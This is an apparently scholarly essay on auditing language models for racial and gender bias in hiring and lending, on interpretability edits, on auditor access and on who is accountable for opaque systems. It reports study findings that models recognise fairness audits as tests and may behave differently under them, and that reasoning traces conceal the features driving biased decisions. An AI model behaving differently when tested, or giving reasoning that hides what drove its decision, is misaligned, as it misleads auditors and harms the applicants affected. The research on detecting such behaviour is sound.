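A model can give different answers to what looks like the same question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice questionnaire that researchers often use to measure models' political leanings. The models' answers changed when they could write freely instead of choosing from a list. Users rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire, so the free-form answers are probably the better guide to what users will see, though they are harder to score.

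Audits of hiring and other decisions have the same difficulty. They disagree about which groups models favour, but they also use different models, names and tasks. An earlier study of charitable aid suggested that the format of the judgement could explain the disagreement. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency). They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

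The reversal didn't appear. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the rating scale than those with White names. This was about half the advantage in the aid study, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no version, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

An audit may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in some of the rankings to test their method. It measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish the result from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest in the aid study, but they couldn't do so in lending or triage.

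The order of the list affected the ranking at least as much as race did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of a name, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* attributes the audit's influence on the results to whether the model is asked to rate or rank, but in Vohra and Ravikiran's results that influence comes from the candidate's position in the list.

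Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested four races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those as bias tests just as often. They may have ranked the applications equal because they recognised a test, or only because otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks.

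To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them. Only 2% of the models' free answers then described the request as a bias test. When the question about its purpose was multiple choice, 70% of answers did, as did 74% for sets with no racial contrast. The measured rate at which models recognise an audit therefore depends on the answer format.

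Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points compared with White ones, a result that nearly misled the researchers. But the two groups in that part of the experiment had different applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. Auditors who use matched pairs can lose the matching when they analyse only part of their data, which makes the comparison less reliable.

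### Realistic prompts and internal edits

The amount of detail in a prompt can matter more than its wording. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With little other information in the prompt, the gaps in interview rates were small, below two percentage points in the four open models. They then added a real company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

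With the details about Meta in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 points to one of 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. These three models' gaps disappeared when they had to write a short justification before answering, and came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

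The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed the most obvious possible cause from the prompt, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page. This rules out one cause in the prompt, but not causes in the pretraining text or in post-training.

They then tried to remove the bias from inside the four open models. Like a word vector, a model's internal activity at each word is a point in a space with many dimensions. Changes in a concept such as gender often correspond to movement in roughly one direction in that space. The method, called affine concept editing, finds this direction and removes the differences along it:

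1. Run the model on prompts about two groups, such as people with White-associated and Black-associated names, and record the average internal activity for each.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction *u* of length 1.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. Whenever the model is used, move its internal activity *v* to that midpoint:

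$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

The product *v*·*u* measures how far the activity lies along the direction. Suppose one group averages 3 and the other 1, so the midpoint *b* is 2. For a candidate at 3.4, the edit subtracts 1.4 along *u* and leaves any activity at right angles to *u* unchanged. Every candidate ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers applied the edit at every word and every layer, for race and gender together. An earlier attempt to move the activity to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

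The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. When résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network, a less obvious clue to race, the models favoured graduates of two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap too, using a direction computed from a separate set of artificial prompts. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to race rather than only to the colleges' prestige, and a list of outputs could not have provided it.

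The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple setting, the average acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points, the figure that Karvonen and Marks emphasise. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. They attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain a rise of 13.5 points. If one group's rate is 12 points below the other's, raising it to match adds only six points to the average. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient towards both groups, which an employer would want to know before using it.

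Like activation patching, the edit is an experiment on the model's internals. It showed that the biased decisions depended on information along these directions. Because the edit acts on every layer at once, it doesn't identify the layer at which the information affects the decision. It also doesn't show how the model came to favour one end of the direction over the other.

White-box methods might also reveal a bias before it appears in a model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks looked for internal features related to race and gender in models that seemed fair in the simple setting. Models in which these features had more influence tended to show larger gaps in the realistic setting. The researchers present this only as a lead, because they tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways. If the pattern holds up, auditors could look for latent bias without guessing which careers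 page will bring it out.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can conceal a bias from an auditor who reads it. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts to bias the models' answers.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers. Examining a model's reasoning can therefore help identify biased models, but reasoning that shows no bias is weak evidence that the answer is fair.

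In hiring, reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender in the settings where outcomes were biased, both with keywords and with a second model, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender in any of the 63 cases. An auditor can detect this bias by comparing the decisions on a matched pair of résumés, but someone who reads a single explanation has nothing to compare it with.

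*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes decisions fairer by switching it on and off in three open models. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. Each pair of cases differed only in the person's sex or race. The models' decisions differed within 688 of 41,404 pairs (1.7%) without reasoning and 3,576 (8.6%) with it. Reasoning removed 620 of the original differences and introduced 3,508 new ones.

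Despite the fivefold increase in differences, the gap between the groups' average outcomes grew in only four of the nine combinations of model and task. It shrank in four and hardly changed in one, so many of the new differences must have cancelled out. A long chain of reasoning can reach a different conclusion after almost any small edit, so some of the differences probably reflect general instability rather than prejudice. Changing an irrelevant detail, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with hobbies, would help to separate the two. Even when instability is the cause, an applicant can be refused a loan that they would have received if only their sex had been different.

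*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports the opposite effect on the word-pairing test. Pan and colleagues think such studies conflict because they measure different kinds of fairness on different tasks. They are probably right, since pairing Julia with arts words has little in common with deciding whether she will repay a loan.

### How much access auditors need

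Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. With access to the weights, auditors can use the model's internal information to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. They can also study its representations, and they can fine-tune it to see whether a little more training brings out a tendency that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

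*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper goes too far when it adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The hiring tests used the same models and résumés with and without a careers page in the prompt, and an auditor who tried only the prompt without the page would have cleared models that showed gaps of up to 11 points when it was included. Black-box results describe the system under the conditions of the test, so the auditor has to choose conditions that resemble its real use.

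The two positions are easier to combine than their titles suggest. White-box audits still need black-box tests, because a direction inside a model means little until someone shows that it changes a decision. Karvonen and Marks had to count interviews to find out whether their edit worked. They could not try the edit on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which showed gaps in the same experiment, because the developers keep the weights private. Access to outputs can be incomplete too. Hofmann and colleagues had to change their method for some of the GPT-4 experiments because OpenAI's interface didn't provide all the word probabilities they needed.

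| What the auditor can use | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Matched applications (Vohra and Ravikiran) | Whether a bias exists under the tested conditions, and its size |
| Weights and internal activity | Edited directions (Karvonen and Marks) | Which internal representations the biased decisions depend on |
| Training data, code and earlier versions | Cross-tuning of OLMo and T5 | Which stage or choice in training produced the bias |

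Auditors have used the first two kinds of access to study the preference for Black candidates in newer models, but they lack the third. The preference could have come from raters who favoured minority candidates, example answers written to counter old prejudices, training that carried a general instruction to avoid discrimination too far, or something in the pretraining text. To choose between these explanations, an auditor would need the developers' example answers and ratings, a base version of each model, and enough computing power to repeat the post-training without the suspected part.

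## The argument that opacity protects biased systems, and the replies

Outside auditors can measure the preference for Black candidates in newer models, but they can't tell where it came from. Some writers draw a broader conclusion from situations like this one: if nobody can follow how a biased system works, the system is protected from criticism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions use some biased systems to make decisions about people.
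2. The people affected cannot follow how such a system reaches its decisions, because its owner keeps it secret or because nobody can read its workings.
3. They therefore cannot detect the bias.
4. If they do detect it, they cannot establish its cause.
5. If they cannot establish the cause, nobody has to answer for the bias.
6. Opacity therefore protects biased systems from criticism.

The middle steps contain three claims: that opacity hides bias, obscures its cause and softens blame. Each could be true without the others. Suppose a manager at a bank secretly tells staff to charge one group more for loans. Outsiders can't detect the bias, but a leaked email would reveal the cause and the culprit. Anyone with an account could measure GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names, while its cause stayed unknown. An employer who read the audit and used the model anyway would still deserve blame.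 Blame can also soften when nothing is hidden. If a city publishes a simple points formula for allocating housing, residents can see that it disadvantages one group and find the line that causes this. They may still forgive a formula more readily than an official who made the same choices by hand.

### Where the argument comes from

The law professor Frank Pasquale argued against secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about companies that score people's credit and reputation, rank search results or run financial markets. He compares the secrecy to a one-way mirror, because companies collect detailed records about people, who can't see what the companies do with them. Because trade-secret law protects the scoring formulas, someone with a bad score can't find out whether it comes from false or biased data. This obstacle is largely legal, so a change in the law could remove much of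 it.

McQuillan's *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) also concerns systems whose workings nobody can read. The title borrows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's term for situations in which a government suspends the law but its actions keep the force of law. McQuillan thinks predictive systems create small versions of this, because they restrict people as a legal ruling would, but without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. In Chicago, for example, an analysis of arrest records, drug offences and known associates produced a "heat list" of 420 people considered likely to be involved in a shooting, and a police commander visited them with a warning. Officials responded to the charge that the police were discriminating against Black residents by pointing to the mathematical nature of the analysis.

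The Chicago case supports the claim about blame better than it supports the other two claims. The critics already suspected discrimination, and the use of arrest records gave them an obvious possible cause. The system's opacity had not prevented their criticism, but the officials used the mathematics to answer it.

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, treats opacity as one obstacle to accountability among several. Twenty years earlier, Helen Nissenbaum had identified four others in computing: too many people build a system for any of them to feel responsible, bugs seem inevitable and therefore excusable, people blame the computer, and software developers refuse to answer for their products. De Laat adds opacity as a fifth and writes that discussion "can hardly get started" while it lasts. That seems too strong, since de Laat also accepts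 that outsiders can test a system they can't see into, though the work is laborious and what they learn is limited. The list also suggests that even a perfectly readable system could escape criticism, because the other four obstacles would remain.

### Testing a system that nobody can read

Human decisions are opaque too, as the computer scientist Edward Felten argues in *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a post on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). If a person decides who receives an award, we can ask whether the decision was fair, but the person may lie or may not know. With an algorithm, we can check whether it received information about an applicant's group, run it again with the group changed, or collect statistics on its decisions. Felten adds that when people complain about opaque algorithms, the usual problem is that somebody has chosen to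 keep the algorithm or its data secret.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) apply the comparison to discrimination law. They accept that people generally have to run a program, not just read its code, to know what it will do. But an investigator only needs to run a hiring program to find out whether it treats women differently. The investigator can't rerun a recruiter's decision, and the recruiter may not know what caught their attention. One eye-tracking study found that recruiters spend about six seconds on a résumé.

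The matched-pair audits support this reply, because they found biases in models that nobody could read.

A reader of Felten's post objected that a bias of around 1% would be hard to detect, which is true for anyone who has only a record of past decisions. Suppose a system accepts 50% of one group and 49% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need records of about 39,000 applicants from each group. Even then, the gap might reflect a difference in qualifications. An auditor who can submit every application twice, changing only the applicant's group, needs much less data because everything else stays the same. If the change alters the decision in 5% of cases, about 3,900 pairs are enough.

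Another difficulty is that a program may never receive the applicant's group but infer it from a neighbourhood or a school. Changing the group field then has no effect, and checking that the field is missing gives false reassurance. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that removing the field can also preserve a bias. If teachers write weaker recommendations for one group, its members might get a 6 out of 10 where equally able students from other groups get a 7. A program that receives the group can learn that its members do better at university than their letters suggest and correct for this, while one that doesn't will rank them too low.

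These replies all depend on access to the system or its decisions. A rejected applicant normally sees one decision and can't submit the application again under another name. McQuillan gives the example of the American no-fly list, where people have to try to take another flight to find out whether they are still listed. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that detecting discrimination could become harder unless the law requires firms to store their training data and other records and make them available for testing.

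The claim that opacity hides bias is true of many secret systems but mostly false of unreadable ones that outsiders can test. Auditors who can't read a system's workings still have to guess which tests will reveal bias, as they did before anyone thought of adding a company's careers page to the prompt.

### Tracing the cause without reading the weights

People can know that a system is biased without knowing why. Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that are often confused: the screener, which scores applicants, and the trainer, which produces the screener from past data. The screener may be unreadable, but people had to give the trainer an outcome to predict, a set of predictors and a procedure for learning from past examples. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, any discrimination by the screener comes from these choices, and any remaining gap between groups reflects differences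 that existed before the program did.

A firm that wants productive data-entry clerks could train its program to predict either how much data people enter or how many hours they spend at work. If women do more of the childcare, predicting hours may count against them even when they enter just as much data. Suppose the firm chose hours, and its program recommends men 8 percentage points more often than women. If an auditor retrains the program to predict the amount of data entered and the gap falls to 2 points, the auditor has learned, without examining the model's weights, that the choice of outcome made a difference of 6 points.

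The same approach can expose a badly or dishonestly trained program. If an auditor trains a much more accurate screener from the firm's data, the firm did not train its own properly. The auditor can also invent a data set in which Black workers perform better than White ones. If the trainer still produces a screener that strongly favours White applicants, the auditor has good reason to suspect that somebody built in that preference.

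The method is harder to apply to language models. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about programs that predict one outcome from a table of facts about people. A language model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and repeating even one of them can be expensive. When the choices interact, as text A and tuning X did, the result also depends on the order in which the auditor changes them. Cross-tuning applied the same idea to OLMo and T5, which was possible only because their developers had released the necessary models and data.

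Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, sees a reason for optimism in the fact that nobody can read a neural network's weights. Programmers understand software they wrote by hand much better than its users do, so a complicated program can conceal its makers' intentions. But the engineers who train a neural network can't interpret its weights either. Their advantage is knowing how they collected the data and how they designed and configured the model, and an auditor could learn all of this from them. Lo expects such an audit to be easier than one of a large conventional program, because the training code is relatively simple and often comes from standard libraries. Lo thinks this would also make it difficult for companies to refuse an audit on the grounds of trade secrecy.

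Lo is probably right that insiders can't find the answer just by inspecting the weights, but insiders have other advantages. They can repeat a stage of a closed model's training. They can also edit its internal activity, whereas Karvonen and Marks could do this only with open models. The data can also be much harder to audit than the code. An auditor could search and count the documents used to train a model like Olmo 3, but could never read them all. Lo recognises that few companies would open their data voluntarily and wants regulation to force them to, so this reply describes what audits could achieve rather than what outsiders can do now.

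Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding. People can understand a system through its design and purpose, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, without following every step in between. Kroll imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review would reject the model even if nobody could follow its calculations. Kroll regards inscrutability as a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", when a company applies machine learning to data without asking what the system should capture.

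Kroll's reply is less helpful for finding the cause of a bias in a language model. We can know that OpenAI designed GPT-3.5-turbo to be a helpful assistant without knowing whether its preference for White names came from web text or from raters. Even access to the training data may not be enough. Gadhia and colleagues had that access for Olmo 3 and still could not explain the model's shift towards female characters. The claim that opacity obscures the cause therefore still partly holds when a model's workings are unreadable, as well as when information about it is kept secret.

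### How responsibility gets passed along

A model that ranks job applicants usually involves several organisations. One collects the training text, a developer trains the model, a vendor builds a recruitment product around it, and an employer buys the product. If the product is biased, the employer can reply that it relied on the vendor, and the vendor that it didn't train the model. The developer can reply that the model learned from the web and that nobody recommended it for hiring, and the organisation that collected the text can reply that it only copied what was there. All of these replies may be true, but they leave the applicant with nobody to complain to.

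Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in some cases nobody is responsible for what a machine does. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. This doesn't work for a machine that learns during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

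The lift is not a very good model for bias, because its mistake was a single event that nobody could have foreseen, while a bias is a pattern across many decisions. A developer who can't predict a model's output for one applicant can still measure its results for ten thousand before releasing it. Developers also usually keep a released model's weights fixed until the next version, so test results don't go out of date as they would for a lift that keeps learning. Once somebody has published an audit, later users can hardly claim they couldn't have known. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, and the same concession would apply to most biased hiring systems. Something like a true responsibility gap may remain for a bias that appears only under conditions no reasonable test would have included.

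Other cases look like a gap because someone wants them to. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), describe a head of department who wants to abolish a field of study and has the authority to do it. To avoid the anger of colleagues, she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way. When people complain, she replies that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering, and give five conditions for it. Applied to an employer with a screening program, they are:

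1. The employer is morally responsible for its hiring.
2. It gives the program a part in causing the decisions.
3. It describes or presents the program as having some relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. It therefore fails to give a proper account of decisions for which it is responsible.

Buying a screening program isn't laundering in itself. An employer who explains why it chose the program, what the program measures and who checks the results meets the first two conditions for laundering and perhaps the third, but not the last two. In laundering, unlike in Matthias's gap, a responsible person exists and has obscured their part in the decision.

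Laundering doesn't require unreadable workings either, since the head of department used a committee of ordinary people, and it can work even with a published formula. Another reader of Felten's post recalled an aunt, a biology professor, who brought her students' marks and asked what weights would give certain students the grades she had in mind. Suppose Ann scored 90 on the exam and 60 on homework, while Ben scored 70 and 85. If the exam counts for 60%, Ann wins by 78 to 76. If it counts for 40%, Ben wins by 79 to 72. A teacher who prefers Ben can publish the second formula, and every student can check the arithmetic without discovering why the teacher chose those weights.

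Making a program's workings readable therefore wouldn't end this kind of evasion. Unreadable workings probably make it easier, though, because it is harder to check a claim that the program is neutral. Experiments can test whether people blame an institution less when a program made the decision.

### Who has to give an account

An institution can require somebody to answer for a decision even when nobody can explain it in detail. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, argues that the debate pays too much attention to algorithms and too little to the people who make and use them. Johnson describes accountability as a social practice in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press, which judges the explanation by shared norms and can impose sanctions. An algorithm can't be the actor because it can't have obligations or face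 consequences. Readable code may help a forum question the people behind the algorithm, but it doesn't create the forum or the norms.

Johnson compares this with the investigation of a collapsed bridge. If a beam failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly or someone allowed too much weight on the bridge. Each question has its own standards and its own people to answer it. Johnson found few comparable standards for choosing data sets or deciding when a model is accurate enough to use.

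Tracing a bias in a language model is harder than this comparison suggests, because investigators can usually find the beam, while researchers often can't find the stage of training that produced the bias. An institution can get round this by deciding in advance who is responsible. Johnson cites a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, under which institutions are responsible for the decisions of algorithms they use even when they can't explain in detail how the algorithms work. Kroll's comparison with medicine supports a similar rule. Doctors can't foresee every outcome, but they are liable if their work falls below the accepted standard of care, and Kroll would likewise call the use of an inadequate system malpractice. Under rules like these, a critic can hold someone responsible without proving the cause of a bias, so an unknown cause no longer implies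 that no one is to blame.

Disclosure can still matter a great deal to oversight bodies. De Laat began with the position that institutions should publish everything, but concluded that only these bodies should have full access. Publishing the data could violate people's privacy, publishing the model could help tax evaders avoid being flagged, and companies would resist giving their methods to competitors. Under this proposal, individuals would receive explanations of decisions about them. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the public would have to trust a body whose evidence they can't examine.

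Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that opacity weakens democratic control but doubts that technical disclosure restores it, because disclosure helps experts far more than ordinary citizens. Telling someone that they would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank may help them reapply, but it gives them no way to question whether that rule is fair. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that.

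One of Pamuk's cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. Within a month and a half, there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas. The government gave the students no evidence or grounds and didn't explain how it used the tool. It could have disclosed all of this even if nobody understood the tool's inner workings.

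### Which premises survive

The argument is much stronger against secrecy than against unreadable workings.

| Claim | When the owner keeps the system secret | When outsiders can test the system but nobody can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity hides bias | Often true, especially if people see only their own result | Mostly false, though tests can miss a bias that appears only in untested conditions |
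| Opacity obscures the cause | True for as long as the data and design choices stay secret | Partly true, even with full access to data and training |
| Opacity softens blame | True where no forum can demand the records | Not a good excuse for a bias that testing would have revealed |

The verdicts on blame are about what people can justly claim, not how they react in practice. They also depend on the kind of criticism. A critic who wants an employer to stop using a biased program only needs to show that it is biased. One who wants the developer to repair it needs to know something about the cause, and one who accuses a particular engineer of prejudice needs to know much more.

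The argument seems stronger than it is when people confuse the two kinds of opacity. Lo warns that institutions can exploit this confusion by using a system's unreadable workings as an excuse for what they have chosen to conceal. GPT-3.5-turbo is opaque in both ways. Nobody at OpenAI could have explained its preference for White names by reading the weights, but the company would have known what instructions it gave its raters.

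## Experiments on people who judge or use biased systems

If people are less angry at a program that discriminates than at a manager who does the same thing, an unreadable program may work as an excuse for discrimination, even if it is a poor one. Psychologists have tested whether people react this way by telling them the same story of discrimination and changing only whether a person or a program made the decision.

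### Anger at a program and at a person

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of hiring. They modelled their scenario on a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. In the scenario, an invented software company called AeonTech receives many applications from women but hires almost none. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets one to five stars and women systematically get fewer. Some participants read that a personnel specialist gave the stars, and others read that a self-learning program did.

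In the main test, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination, from 0 to 100. The average was 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the program, a gap of 12.3 points, or 0.42 standard deviations (*d*). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the specialist's story would be angrier than a randomly chosen reader of the program's story about 62% of the time.

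Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit, and they think it arises because people see less prejudice in a program. Participants also rated how far the specialist or the program was sexist, disliked women and so on, and the averages were 74.7 and 59.4. Among people who had read the same version, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 more points of outrage. The difference in perceived prejudice therefore predicts a gap in outrage of

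$$15.3\times 0.85\approx 13.0\text{ points},$$

which is slightly more than the whole gap. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The same people gave both ratings within minutes, so their anger may have led them to see prejudice, as well as the other way round.

The researchers also needed a larger sample than they had planned. The gap among their first 240 participants could plausibly have been due to chance (*p* = .098), so they registered a plan to continue to about 800. Collecting more data after a disappointing result raises the risk of a false positive, but the final result was far too strong (*p* < .001) for that to explain it, and the deficit also appeared in five replications. Its size ranged from *d* = 0.80 in a sample of 122 people to 0.26 in a sample of 1,503 chosen to resemble the British population. The British figure is probably the best guide to the general public.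 It means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the human would be angrier about 57% of the time.

Two of the studies tried to change how prejudiced the program seemed. In one, some participants read that the program came from a company run by men and known for its hostility to women and for paying them less. Others read that it came from a company run by women that paid everyone equally. Outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.83 for the sexist company's program and 4.96 for the other, compared with 5.85 for a human who discriminated in the same way. A sexist maker was therefore enough to close the gap in outrage between program and human. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at how the company treated its own staff. They also point out that a company could reduce public anger by employing a diverse team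 of programmers, even if its program discriminates just as much. But the make-up of the team is weak evidence about the program's bias, because that bias may have come from the training data.

The other study left the programmers out. It described the program either as a calculating tool or as something that forms tastes and opinions like a person. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 on the 100-point scale, but outrage stayed at about 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike program also attracts more trust and forgiveness, which cancelled out the effect of the perceived prejudice. They may be right, but they had predicted that outrage would rise too, so the evidence for their explanation of the deficit is weaker than the evidence that the deficit exists.

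If people are less angry at programs than at humans because they find programs mysterious, the difference should be smaller among those who know more about AI. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the difference was larger for those who rated their own knowledge of AI as high and undetectable for those who rated it as low. The sample is small and people are poor judges of their own knowledge, but the result does not support this explanation.

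### Anger at the organisation

Being less angry about what a program did is different from being less angry at the company that used it. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at AeonTech both before and after participants learned of the discrimination:

| First stage of hiring | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| Program | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

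The increase was smaller for the company with the program, as the researchers had predicted. But many participants already disliked the idea of a program screening applicants, and the company that used one ended up at least as unpopular as the other. Participants judged the company with the program a little less harshly, at 54.4 against 59.7, only when they compared two discriminating companies side by side. Companies that hired unusually many women also got less credit if a program was responsible.

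The difference was larger when the question was about legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination, and asked how liable they considered the company. The average rating was 66.6 when the specialist had rated the applicants and 49.1 when the program had. Participants had read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, so they had some reason to doubt it in the program's case, since a program can't dislike women, although a manager who chose it might. The researchers don't call the outrage deficit irrational.

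Studies that ask directly about responsibility mostly find that organisations and officials can't shift it to a program. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had used an outside supplier. An employer may therefore persuade some people by saying that it relied on a vendor, even if it can't by saying that it relied on a program.

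Experiments in the United States found similar results for judges. Respondents read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver on probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. Legal scholars had worried that a judge who followed an algorithm's advice would escape blame. In two representative samples from 2021, respondents blamed such a judge slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. In a third sample, from 2022, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some respondents seem to have thought that the judge had given up a duty to use their own judgement. The story involved no discrimination and the judge made the final decision, so it tests a milder kind of delegation than AeonTech's.

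People can even hold a person more responsible for a mistake when that person shares a task with an AI rather than another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people in four studies to consider a two-member team that processes bank loans, made up of either two humans or a human and an AI system. The team makes a harmful mistake, in some versions by discriminating, and nothing indicates which member caused it. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the human and had reason to shift the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because people see the AI as doing what others set it to do and the human as free to object.

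These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different reactions. Bigman and colleagues mostly measured anger at an act, which depends on the motive people see behind it, and a program doesn't seem to have much of a motive. The other researchers asked who should be held responsible for the result, and participants looked for a person or an institution. Looking for someone to hold responsible could still protect the organisations most able to correct a bias. A loan officer who works with a biased model is an obvious person to hold responsible, but may have had no part in choosing the model or its training data.

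### Noticing a bias without being told

Bigman and colleagues always told participants that discrimination had occurred before measuring their reactions to it. Their studies therefore test how people react to a known bias, and can't show whether opacity hides one. A study of that question would have to leave participants to notice the bias themselves.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, came closer to this. For each of ten loan applicants in turn, their 179 participants read a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay, and then learned whether the applicant had repaid. About half the participants believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and the rest believed they came from a statistical model. In the biased version, the predictions were right about all five men but classed all five women as bad risks,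 although four of them had repaid. The unbiased version had the same number of mistakes, split equally between men and women.

The predictions were identical under both labels, but participants judged the model more harshly than the analyst. They rated it less fair (*d* = 0.33) and less understandable (*d* = 0.41), and were less willing to have their own bank use it (*d* = 0.53). In written comments, several participants called the biased model sexist, while two who had seen the analyst reject every woman described the analyst as fair. Participants in this experiment seem to have noticed the bias less when the predictions were labelled as a human's rather than a statistical model's.

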